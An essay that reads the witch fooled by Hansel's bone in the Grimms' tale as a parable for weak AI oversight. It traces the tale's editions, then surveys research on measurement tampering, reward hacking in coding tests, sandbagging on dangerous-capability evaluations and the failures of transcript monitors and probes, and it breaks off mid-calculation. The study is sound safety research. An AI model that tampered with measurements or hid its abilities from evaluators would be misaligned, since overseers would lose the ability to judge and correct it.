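# Hansel's Bone: The Fooled Witch as a Parable of Deceiving a Weak Overseer

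## The episode in Grimm and how the witch's weak eyes entered it

"Hansel and Gretel" is a German fairy tale that Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm published in 1812 as number 15 of their *Kinder- und Hausmärchen* (Children's and Household Tales). In one episode, a witch keeps Hansel in a cage and fattens him to eat. Each morning she asks to feel his finger to check whether he is fat yet. He holds out a small bone instead, and she thinks he is still thin.

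The episode resembles a problem in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm. People have to check systems that may perceive or understand more than they do and may have a reason to mislead them. No one writing about AI safety seems to have used the witch and the bone as a parable of this problem. The comparison depends a good deal on what the Grimms wrote, which changed over time.

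In the last edition the Grimms published, a woodcutter's wife talks him into abandoning his two children, Hansel and Gretel, in the forest during a famine. The first time, Hansel drops white pebbles along the path and the children follow them home. The second time he has only breadcrumbs, and birds eat them. After days of wandering, the children come to a house made of bread, with a cake roof and sugar windows, and start eating it. The old woman who lives there gives them a good dinner and puts them to bed. She is a witch, and she built the house to attract children. She locks Hansel up to fatten him and puts Gretel to work. Gretel pushes the witch into the oven and frees Hansel, and the two take the witch's jewels home to their father, whose wife has died.

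### The cage, the bone and the oven

The details come from an English translation of the Grimms' *Hansel and Gretel* that matches the 1857 text. The witch carries Hansel to a little stable and locks him behind a grated door. She orders Gretel to cook for him and tells her that she will eat him when he is fat. Hansel gets the best food and Gretel gets crab shells.

Every morning the witch creeps to the stable and tells Hansel to stretch out his finger, so that she can feel whether he will soon be fat. Hansel holds out a little bone instead. The old woman, "who had dim eyes", cannot see it, thinks it is his finger, and is astonished that he puts on no weight. This is reasonable, since she knows what he has been eating, but she does nothing about it except repeat the test the next morning.

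After four weeks the witch loses patience and tells Gretel that she will kill and cook Hansel the next day, "fat or lean." She still takes the bone for his finger and believes he is thin, but she has decided to go ahead anyway.

The trick with the bone keeps the witch from killing Hansel for four weeks. On the last morning he is still behind the grated door, and Gretel has had to hang up the cauldron and light the fire. Gretel saves him with a second trick. The witch tells her to creep into the oven and see whether it is hot enough for the bread, meaning to shut the door and bake her. Gretel guesses her plan and says she does not know how to get in. The witch calls her a silly goose and puts her own head in to show her. Gretel pushes her in, shuts the iron door and bolts it.

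The delay may not have helped. The oven enters the story because the witch is about to cook Hansel, and it presumably would have done so whichever day she chose.

### Seven editions

The witch's dim eyes seem to be the obvious explanation of the episode, but they were added to the tale later. The Grimms revised their collection over 45 years. *Grimm Brothers' Home Page* lists seven editions (1812, 1819, 1837, 1840, 1843, 1850 and 1857). *The Fairytales of the Brothers Grimm*, a chapter in a scholarly book, gives the same sequence and adds that each edition differs from the rest.

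The University of Lausanne's *Hänsel und Grethel* prints the seven German versions of the tale in order but without dates. One detail helps to tie the texts to the years. The famine first appears in the fifth text, and SurLaLune Fairy Tales' *Annotations for Hansel and Gretel*, a commentary on the tale by Heidi Anne Heiner, also puts its arrival in the fifth edition. The changes that bear on the bone are these:

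| Edition | At the cage | At the oven |
|---|---|---|
| 1812 | Hansel always holds out a little bone; no explanation | The witch says her eyes are weak and asks Gretel to look at the bread |
| 1819 | As in 1812 | As in 1812 |
| 1837 | He holds out the bone "instead of the finger" | As in 1812 |
| 1840 | The test, until now "every day", takes place "every morning" | As in 1812, but Gretel sees through the plan herself; before, God gave her the idea |
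| 1843 | The witch has dim eyes and takes the bone for his fingers | She asks Gretel to check the heat and says nothing about her eyes |
| 1850 | As in 1843; an earlier passage now describes the eyesight and scent of witches | As in 1843 |
| 1857 | As in 1850 | As in 1843 |

In the first four editions, the trick works without explanation. In 1812 Hansel sticks out a *Knöchlein*, a little bone, and the witch wonders why he is not gaining weight. The phrase the Grimms added in 1837 makes the substitution explicit but no more believable. A reader in 1840 could suppose that the witch was stupid or the stable was dark, or could look for no explanation, since tricks of this kind usually succeed in fairy tales.

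In these four editions, the witch's weak eyes come up only at the oven, where she mentions them herself. She asks Gretel to look in and see whether the bread is nicely brown. "Meine Augen sind schwach" (my eyes are weak), she says, and she cannot see that far. If Gretel cannot see either, she should sit on the board and let the witch push her in for a closer look. The witch wants Gretel inside the oven, so she has a reason to invent an ailment, and the Grimms never confirm that her eyes are bad.

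The 1843 edition drops that speech, and the narrator now says in the cage scene that the witch has *trübe Augen*, dim or clouded eyes. Her bad eyes, previously a false excuse, are now real and explain how Hansel deceives her. Wilhelm Grimm probably moved the detail on purpose, since both changes appear in the same edition, but this is a guess. He borrowed some language from an Alsatian version of the tale that August Stöber published in 1842. He could have taken the weak eyes from Stöber too, but that is a much weaker guess.

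Besides changing the witch's eyes, the 1843 edition made her impatient. In the earlier texts, she just announces one evening, after four weeks, that she will slaughter Hansel whether he is fat or not. The 1843 edition also added the "full red cheeks" she admires on the sleeping children the morning she locks Hansel up, a detail that is hard to reconcile with her clouded eyes.

In 1850 the Grimms turned one old woman's complaint into a general rule about witches, who "have red eyes, and cannot see far" but have a keen scent, like animals, and notice when people come near. This explains the bone less well than the 1843 version did, because someone who cannot see far may still see clearly what a boy is holding out in front of her.

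The witch's dim eyes only partly explain her mistake. She asks for Hansel's finger so that she can feel it, and a bone has no skin, warmth or flesh. The Grimms never say why she can't tell the difference by touch. Her mistake is slightly bigger in the German than in the English, because in the German she asks for Hansel's fingers, in the plural, and accepts one little bone.

SurLaLune Fairy Tales, drawing on Olderr's work on symbols, treats the witch's poor eyesight as a sign of poor reasoning, but the history of the text suggests that it excuses her mistake. Until 1843, a reader could assume that she saw well and was a fool to take a bone for a finger. Her weak eyes also fit a wider pattern that Schmiesing describes in *Disability, Deformity, and Disease in the Grimms' Fairy Tales*, in which the brothers' editing over seven editions did much to shape how disability appears in the collection.

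### What the Grimms leave out

The Grimms do not say where Hansel got the bone. In retellings, he often finds it in the cage, or it is a chicken bone. The New York Public Library catalogued an illustration by Grot Johann and Brend'amour, from a German edition of 1912, as *The witch mistakes the chicken bone for Hans' finger*. Joyce Thomas, quoted by SurLaLune Fairy Tales, suggests that the bone could be what is left of the last child in the cage. The simplest source would be Hansel's own dinner, which would mean that the food meant to fatten him also gave him a way to hide his weight gain. Nothing in the German text favours any of these explanations over the others.

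The trick varies widely in the French versions that *Hänsel und Grethel* prints beside the German ones. In one, the boy, here called Jeannot, sits in a henhouse and holds out a chicken bone to an ogress. She had used a better method on the first morning, when she felt the children all over while they slept and decided that they were not plump enough. Another version has no trick. Jean gives the witch his real little finger, and she is still surprised that he is not getting fatter. Perhaps the translator misread *Knöchlein*.

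The Grimms never say that Hansel gets fat, though most readers assume he does because otherwise the bone hides nothing. From 1843 on, the narrator remarks that after four weeks Hansel "still remained thin". This is probably the witch's view, but it could also be literally true. A half-starved boy in a cage might have stayed thin on good food, in which case the witch was right by accident when she felt the bone. The comparison with AI requires that Hansel does get fat and the bone conceals it.

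The Grimms did not invent the trick. Folklorists sort tales by plot using the ATU catalogue, named after its makers Aarne, Thompson and Uther. Uther (2024) describes updating it in his *Introduction to the Revised and Supplemented Edition*. "Hansel and Gretel" is type 327A, one of a family of tales about children who are caught by an ogre and escape by cleverness.

Single elements that recur across tales have a separate index, Thompson's (1955) *Motif-index of folk-literature*, which lists the bone as G82.1.1. In this motif, a captive sticks out a bone instead of a finger when a cannibal tries to test his fatness. It comes under G82, in which a cannibal fattens a victim, and G82.1, in which the cannibal cuts the captive's finger as the test. The Grimms' witch only feels the finger. Thompson cites a Korean example alongside the European ones, and the Grimms' own notes mention a Tyrolean boy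 who holds out a bit of stick. Thompson's wording for the motif does not mention weak eyes.

Thompson also reserves the numbers G500 to G599 for ways of defeating ogres, but he files the bone trick with the habits of cannibals. That placement fits, because the trick leaves the captive in his cage.

### Overseer, proxy and evaluation

Three terms from work on AI carry the comparison.

An *overseer* is the person or system that checks another agent's behaviour or state and acts on the result. When the agent is an AI model, the overseer may be an engineer who reads its output, a team that decides whether to release it to the public, or another model that screens its work. Somebody who looks at a model's test scores only out of curiosity is not an overseer, because they don't act on what they see. The witch is an overseer because she checks Hansel's finger and intends to kill him once it feels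 fat enough.

A *proxy* is something easy to measure that stands in for what the overseer cares about. The witch wants Hansel's body to be fat, but she checks his finger because it is easier to reach through a grating and fingers tend to thicken along with the rest of a person. AI developers rely on proxies constantly. For example, they use a fixed list of checks to measure whether code will work in every situation a customer might put it in, and the approval of human raters to measure whether answers are true.

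The tale has a second proxy, which the Grimms added in 1819. While the children wait by the fire in the forest, they hear what sounds like an axe and conclude that their father is close by. The sound comes from a branch he has tied to a tree, which the wind knocks back and forth. This time an adult fakes the signal and the children rely on it. In both tricks, the signal doesn't match what it should indicate. AI researchers call this kind of trick measurement tampering.

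An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It can be a set of exam questions, a programming job, or a staged situation where the model could break a rule. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or train it further. The witch's test is an evaluation with a single item, which she repeats the same way every morning for four weeks.

The witch would kill Hansel if he did well on her test, which is to feel whether his finger is fat. A model can be in a milder version of that position if a high score would lead its developers to restrict or retrain it, and deliberately scoring low to avoid this is called sandbagging. Sandbagging requires knowing what the test is for. In the Grimms' tale, the witch explains this only to Gretel, in the house, so the reader has to assume that Hansel guessed it when the witch asked about his finger or that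 Gretel told him when she brought his food.

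## Measurement tampering: replacing the thing that is measured

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as a case where an AI system interferes with several measurements so that they give an "illusion of good results", when it has not produced the outcome its developers wanted. One of the paper's examples is a coding model trained using tests of its code. The model may learn to force the tests to pass, which can be easier than writing code that works.

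Hansel's bone fits this definition loosely. The witch gets a false reading because he interferes with her test. But she relies on only one kind of measurement, and he fakes a result she doesn't want.

### Three ways a reading can mislead

A proxy may be poor from the start. Roger and colleagues mention websites that measure users' satisfaction by the time they spend on the site. Someone who can't find the button to cancel a subscription also spends a long time there. The witch would have had this problem if she had judged Hansel's weight by the length of his hair.

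A measure also tends to stop tracking a goal once people treat the measure as the target, which is known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the witch had rewarded Gretel whenever Hansel's finger got thicker. Gretel could have fed him very salty food, which makes fingers swell. The witch would have felt his real finger and judged its thickness correctly, but a thick finger would no longer have meant that he was fat.

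Tampering changes what the sensor receives or reports. A finger is a fair proxy for a boy's weight, but Hansel gave the witch a bone to feel instead. A better proxy, such as his upper arm, would not have helped her if he could have swapped that too.

Goodhart's law and tampering overlap in AI, because the pressure to score well on a proxy can both make it unreliable and lead a model to tamper with it. Roger and colleagues treat tampering as a kind of specification gaming, in which a system meets the stated objective but not its purpose. They acknowledge that whether tampering counts as specification gaming depends on how developers write the objective. If developers reward the appearance of a diamond in a vault, a faked picture meets the objective as written, but if they reward the diamond actually being there, the picture corrupts the information they use to give the reward.

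### The diamond and the camera

The diamond comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. The diamond is in a vault whose locks and sensors are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates them. A camera is pointed at the diamond.

The AI includes a predictor that takes the current camera image and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve of.

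One sequence of actions might keep the robber out, while another might let him take the diamond and leave a fake, or feed the camera a false image. People can't follow the actions themselves, and the predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal in each case, so they give the same approval whether the diamond is safe or stolen.

More cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera at once. They also think it would be dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

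Developers would rather get the predictor's information about the diamond directly. If it can predict that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, its calculations presumably represent the theft somewhere. Developers could add a *reporter*, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They could train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones.

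But two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has worked out about the diamond, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video. They agree on all the easy cases, so the training doesn't favor the honest direct translator. If people mislabel some of those cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes. Given a faked video, the human simulator would answer that the diamond is safe.

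Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool a second person, who observes it. The operator would then label what really happened, so a reporter that copied the fooled observer would be penalized in training. They object that a reporter could instead imitate a much more careful observer, who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. That reporter would pass the training and still give wrong answers about tricks that no human would understand.

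The same thing could happen to the witch. Suppose she trained an assistant to tell her whether Hansel was fat, and graded its answers by what she concluded from the bone. If Hansel was getting fat, she would mark an honest assistant wrong every morning and reward one that answered "thin".

### A simulated hand and a set of tests

Christiano had already seen a simple version of this problem. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better. They wanted one robot to grasp a ball, but it learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. They added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth. As with the bone, the sensor worked, but what was put in front of it was misleading.

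More recently, in February 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a document on the model's safety and testing) that the model occasionally made tests of its code pass without solving the problem. Most often it wrote code that returned the values the tests checked for. This is close to what Hansel does, because the tests run as written, but on something made to satisfy them. Sometimes the model changed the tests themselves, which is more like numbing the witch's fingers.

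### The 2023 benchmark

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four text datasets to test whether a model's own knowledge could expose tampering. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and one true outcome.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a protector and a robber alter a list | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether it prints the word "Diamond" | The diamond is still in the list |
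| Generated stories | A story about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and by checking transactions | The money is in the account |
| Text properties | A text with instructions to alter it under certain conditions | Whether the altered text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The last condition holds |
| Function correctness | A program and five to ten tests | Whether it passes each test | The program is correct |

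OpenAI's model GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the true outcome for the stories, because no one would actually give an AI a billion-dollar target and audit it.

In the *trusted* part of each dataset, the measurements always match the truth, as they would in cases simple enough for people to check. In the untrusted part, some examples are *fake positives*, where every measurement is positive but the outcome is not. Fake positives make up between 2 and 13 percent of the training examples. A detector has to tell them from *real positives* without being trained on the true outcomes of any untrusted examples.

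The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers trained a detector on the true outcomes to set a realistic ceiling.

The simplest methods train a model only on the trusted examples, or train it to predict the measurements in the hope that it will be less confident about the fakes. Most of the others use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The most successful method was "probing for evidence of tampering". If two measurements are positive and one is negative, someone may have tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. The researchers trained a probe to tell such examples from trusted ones, and hoped it would also recognise tampering that had worked completely.

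A "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives will look more unusual. Another method erases the model's information about whether all the measurements are positive, in the hope that a probe will then learn the truth instead. Exclusion fine-tuning omits the suspect examples, those with all measurements positive, from part of the training.

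On the diamonds, the tampering probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The paper's summary table describes four methods as close to the ceiling, but its results section says that none of them are. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post by the same researchers, agrees with the results section.

The other datasets were harder. On the stories, the tampering probe did best but scored well below a nearly perfect ceiling, and some simpler methods ranked fakes above real successes. On text properties, the probe beat the simplest methods but again scored below the ceiling. On function correctness, none of the new methods beat the simplest ones.

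The researchers suspect that this last failure is related to the dataset. A program that passes some tests and fails others usually has a bug, so mixed results are poor evidence of tampering. The mismatch between Hansel's meals and his thin finger is poor evidence too, since illness can keep a well-fed boy thin.

In one variant of the stories, the text stated whether the auditor would find signs of tampering, and the tampering probe stopped working. The probe had probably learned to detect whether the overseer would notice tampering rather than whether any had happened. Such a probe would have missed Hansel's trick with the bone, because the witch never noticed it.

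Even the good scores come from easy conditions, because the researchers created the tampering themselves and did not train any model to evade the detectors.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Since then, some researchers have kept looking for tampering inside the model, and others have looked for cheating in the record of what it did.

The first approach has produced uneven results. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up work proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which looks for cases where a model produces a familiar output through an unfamiliar internal process. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried this on models trained to behave differently depending on whether a prompt mentions Alice or Bob. The average score for a Mistral model was 0.91 on population questions but 0.52 on science questions. For a Meta model, averages on the same five datasets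 ranged from 0.42 to 0.53, about what guessing would give.

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) returned to the 2023 benchmark. In trusted examples, "the diamond is there" and "the measurements are positive" are always true together, so a model could learn either. Their method trains several classifiers that agree on those examples and disagree confidently about some of the new ones. A person can then use a few correct labels to choose between them. They report "competitive" performance on the benchmark without using the untrusted measurements. This makes the method easier to apply, but someone still has to find those few correct labels.

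Detectors that read the record of a coding agent's work do better. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems and made it easy for them to write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. A language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating. Tests hidden from the agents added little, which is surprising because they seem the obvious defence against a program that has memorised the visible ones.

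*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports that a small model was nearly as accurate as a language-model judge, scoring 0.947 against 0.951 on a scale like the benchmark's. With false alarms held to 5 percent, the small model caught 83 percent of the cheating and the judge caught 71 percent. The small model cost roughly one ten-thousandth as much per record. The American standards agency NIST also advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating.

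These higher scores don't mean that anyone has solved the diamond problem. A judge can recognise cheating when an agent edits a test file, because the edit is in the record and its purpose is fairly clear. In the diamond problem, people have the full list of actions and still can't tell what the actions do.

### Faking failure

Roger and colleagues score detectors only on examples where every measurement is positive, because developers reward models for positive measurements, which gives models an incentive to fake them. Bad code that passes its tests may end up in a product. When good code fails them, the model mistakenly gets a low reward and learns to write code that both works and looks as if it works.

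The bone is the opposite case. The witch hopes for a fat finger and gets a thin one, so the benchmark would exclude Hansel's trick from the score. The closest parallel is in the generated stories, where hackers sometimes try to convince the auditor that the AI has missed its profit target. But these hackers are outsiders interfering with someone else's results, and the researchers included them to make detection harder.

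Most of the definition still applies after the change. The witch's reading is false because Hansel has interfered with it, and his real weight is the same as before. The part about "good results" has to be dropped, or at least qualified, because whether a result is good depends on who is judging it. A thin finger is a good result for Hansel, and it can also be one for an overseer if the test is for something dangerous and a low reading means it is safe to continue.

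The requirement for multiple measurements is a bigger problem. Roger and colleagues include it because several robust measurements are unlikely to go wrong together by chance. Repeating the test doesn't help the witch, because the same bone defeats it each time. They allow that one rich measurement, such as a video, can replace several. Touch could have been such a measurement, but the witch seems to notice only thickness.

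### Whether tampering requires intent

Hansel knows what the witch wants to find out and means to mislead her. An AI system may do neither, so one could object that the comparison implies a motive the system may not have.

In the diamond example, Christiano and colleagues point out that whether a camera shows what is really in the room is a fact about the world, so people can ask about it without deciding whether the AI is "trying" to do something or "lying". Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains how tampering could arise by accident. If corrupting the sensors is easier than achieving the goal, developers who select for good-looking results may build systems that corrupt the sensors. The simulated hand's behavior probably arose this way. People's choices rewarded whatever looked like a grasp, so the hand didn't need any idea of the people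 watching.

Roger and colleagues are less clear about whether tampering requires intention. Their glossary limits it to cases that require some "intention" (their quotation marks), but their benchmark counts a wrong program as a fake positive if it happens to pass its tests. They do call their datasets toy versions of the problem. "Intention" makes most sense if it covers any process that favours fooling the measurement, whether a plan or a training method.

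Intent affects what an overseer should expect next. If the witch had asked to feel Hansel's arm, he would probably have looked for another trick. The simulated hand could have found a new one only through more training. An overseer can't tell from a false reading which kind of system produced it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls an agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right, and as long as the coin stayed there, nobody could have told by watching whether it was pursuing the coin or just running right.

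## Sandbagging: hiding readiness because of what follows

In the Grimm tale, the witch announces her rule on the morning she locks Hansel up: "When he is fat I am going to eat him." This gives him a reason to seem thin. If she had promised to release him once he was fat, he would have held out the thickest thing he could find. His finger wouldn't have mattered if she had fixed a day for the slaughter, and it stops mattering once she loses patience.

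An AI model may have the same kind of reason to sandbag. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, credits the term to *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2024). That paper showed that leading models could score badly on tests of dangerous abilities and still do well elsewhere. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out that regulations based on such tests may underestimate what models can do.

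The closest thing to the witch's rule is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could, for example, help someone break into computer systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring. In contrived experiments, some models have scored lower after reading that a good score would have consequences they were meant to avoid.

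Hansel hides his readiness for the same reason a sandbagging model does, to avoid what follows, but his method is measurement tampering. A model that sandbags gives worse answers than it could, and its score accurately records those answers. Hansel can't make his finger thinner, so he gives the witch a bone to feel instead. He also hides the state of his body rather than a skill, but this matters little to the witch, who only wants to know whether he is ready.

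### Why a finger might feel thin

After four weeks of good food, a thin finger could mean that Hansel is ill and can't gain weight. It could mean that the test is poor, since some people get fat around the middle and keep slim fingers. Or he could be hiding the weight he has gained. A low score on an AI test has the same possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, the questions may be badly written, or the model may be holding back. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is relative to the model's real ability, which may be unknown.

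The witch could have estimated how likely each explanation was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she starts with a 5 percent suspicion that a captive will substitute something for his finger, and that a substitute always feels thin. A well-fed boy who shows his real finger has a 2 percent chance of still feeling thin after four weeks, whether because he is ill or because his fingers are slim. The probability that he has made a substitution is then:

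0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.72

That is about 72 percent. Out of 1,000 captives, 50 would hold out a substitute and 19 of the other 950 would hold out a real finger that feels thin, so 50 of the 69 apparently thin fingers would be fakes.

This depends heavily on the 2 percent figure. Hansel has just lived through a famine, and if one honest boy in five would still feel thin to the touch after four weeks, the probability of a substitution drops to 21 percent.

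The witch should have grown more suspicious as time passed. On the first morning any half-starved boy feels thin, so the test leaves her suspicion at 5 percent. If half of honest boys would still feel thin after two weeks, it should then be about 10 percent. Her suspicion should rise because of the food he has eaten, almost regardless of how many times she has felt the bone.

The witch would be wrong to treat each morning's reading as independent evidence, because a boy who really is thin on Monday will still be thin on Tuesday. Counting the last two readings as separate 2 percent coincidences would bring her estimate to 99 percent. Developers who run a test a hundred times can likewise rule out bad luck, but they can't tell a model that is unable to answer from one that consistently holds back.

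*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a different kind of test from psychologists, who use it to check whether patients are exaggerating their impairments. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing will guess about a quarter of the answers correctly. Someone who scores far below that must know many of the right answers and be avoiding them. The witch had a similar clue, since a bare little bone is presumably thinner than any living boy's finger. But small language models that the researchers told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so this test would be a poor way to catch them.

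*Propensities Please* asks a model harmless questions, then asks them again with a note presenting them as a dangerous-capability evaluation in which high scorers will undergo "sabotage-capability removal". It counts only the questions that the model got right without the note, so any drop is less likely to be due to simple inability. The witch could have tried the same comparison by also asking for Hansel's finger on another pretext, such as trying on a ring.

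### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could tell these explanations apart. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, set two teams of three or four people against each other.

The red team prepared five language models. Two scored below their ability on some tests unless the input contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that they still had the ability. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science, hacking and noughts and crosses.

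In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The percentages below are the team's estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
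| Oak | Sandbagging on the hacking test only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with too many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". The team's high estimates are probably somewhat exaggerated, because it could win only by giving every sandbagger an estimate of at least 90 percent.

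Reading transcripts failed against Cedar because its wrong answers looked like a weaker model's ordinary mistakes. Reading transcripts also made benign models such as Yew look guilty. Yew was a copy of the blue team's small trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing, like a boy who can't be fattened. The team found its failures suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better.

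Changing the prompts didn't help much either. The blue team looked for prompts that raised a model's score by a surprising amount, but seemingly irrelevant prompts also raised benign models' scores, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

The probes, which the blue team had trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, were the best method in the first phase. They gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on Cedar's scores.

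### Elicitation and its false alarms

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. In the second phase, the blue team tried this by training a model on a single correct solution to a test question, taken from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose above the level the password unlocked, and the team correctly concluded that Cedar was sandbagging.

The same method would probably have exposed Oak, but the blue team ran out of time to train it on the hacking test. When the researchers trained it on the test after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised the score by only 13, so the training must have made Oak better at the test as well as removing the sandbagging.

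Benign models improved too, which caused false alarms. It is as if the witch's method of making Hansel show his real finger also fattened it a little. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the blue team kept suspecting it. The trusted reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning questions. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100 percent because the opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves.

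Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who only wants an accurate score can train every model on an example without knowing which ones sandbag. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection is still worthwhile because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

Elicitation also has practical limits. Outside testers often can't train the models they examine, and for open-ended work such as research, correct examples may be hard to produce. The examples have to come from the right test. Training on other tests brought out much of Cedar's hidden ability but did nothing for Oak on the hacking test.

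It isn't clear how well these results apply to a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Taylor and Bloom suggest in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that their models may have been unrealistically hard to catch, because the red team trained them directly to sandbag and they didn't have to reason about when to underperform. The models may also have been unrealistically easy to fix, since a model with its own goals might resist. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no benign models. Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

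### Sandbagging checks in 2026 system cards

Anthropic has checked for sandbagging by having one model read transcripts of another's dangerous-capability tests. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on an Anthropic system card, quotes the card's description of a check on 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts. For Claude Mythos Preview, according to the notes in *Sandbagging*, 597 of the 1,000 transcripts came from a "helpful-only" version of the model answering biology questions. The ordinary version refuses such questions more often, which also lowers its score. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging in the later Mythos 5.1.

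This is only modestly reassuring, since reading transcripts was one of the methods that failed against Cedar. But Cedar didn't need to reason about underperforming, and a model that did might reveal its plan. According to the commentary on Opus 4.6, Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. The commentary doubts this will last and suspects it will fail when it matters most.

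OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra give some support to that doubt. When OpenAI told the model to sandbag, Astra could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging. OpenAI also acknowledges that someone who sees only a model's actions would struggle to tell deliberate failure from inability. Neither point shows that Astra sandbags when no one asks it to. Its Critical result in cybersecurity is some evidence that it either didn't try to hide its hacking ability or didn't hide it well.

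Another precaution doesn't require detecting sandbagging. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it counts refusals as successes when estimating the most a model might be able to do. The witch could have done the same by assuming that Hansel was fat whenever he refused to show his finger. But this wouldn't have helped her, because he held out a bone every time she asked.

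### Siding with the deceiver

Readers want Hansel's trick with the bone to work. The witch considers it "a day to celebrate" when she eats a child. In the 1812 text of *Hänsel und Grethel* she burns to death miserably, and later editions add that she is godless. Hansel is a hungry child whose parents have abandoned him, and nobody thinks he owes it to the witch to show her his real finger.

Arguably, this spoils the tale as a parable about overseeing AI. It casts the developer as a cannibal and the model as an innocent boy, so a reader who learned about sandbagging from it might conclude that models should do it. Another problem is that Hansel's weight endangers only Hansel, whereas a model that can break into computer systems endangers other people, and developers test for that ability to protect them.

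The witch is disappointed when Hansel's finger feels thin, which gives her a reason to question it. A developer who wants to release a model has less reason to question a low score on a dangerous-capability test, and so may be easier to fool.

The incentive to deceive doesn't depend on who is in the right. Suppose a school nurse takes children's temperatures before a trip and keeps anyone with a fever at home. A feverish child who wants to go benefits from a low reading, as Hansel does, and might hold the thermometer under a cold tap. The nurse is protecting the other children, and the child is wrong to trick her. But her test is open to the same kind of deception as the witch's, because the child knows what a high reading leads to and can lower it. The tale can explain why an overseer should expect deception without settling whether the deception is justified.

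The incentive carries over, though, only if a model has something like a wish to avoid the consequences of a high score, which is less certain than Hansel's wish not to be eaten. Taylor and colleagues also describe ways that sandbagging could arise without such a wish. Developers might try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it, or someone might deliberately train a model to fail safety tests. In the second case the deceiver is the person who trained the model, and the tale has no equivalent.

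## Weak overseers: what the witch could and could not know

The witch feels something thin whether Hansel is lean and holds out his finger or fat and holds out a bone. She can't tell these cases apart by touch alone, and she has relied on little else since the Grimms gave her dim eyes in 1843.

An overseer has *partial observability* when they see only part of the situation they are judging. Every overseer has this problem to some extent. It matters most when different situations look the same but call for different decisions. The witch wants to wait if Hansel is lean and cook him if he is fat, but the bone he holds out feels the same to her in both cases.

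### What a thin finger is worth

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the witch is 80 percent sure Hansel is fat before she touches anything, because she knows what he has been eating. She takes for granted that he will show her his finger. A fat boy's finger feels thin 5 percent of the time and a lean boy's feels thin 95 percent of the time. After she feels something thin, the probability that he is fat is:

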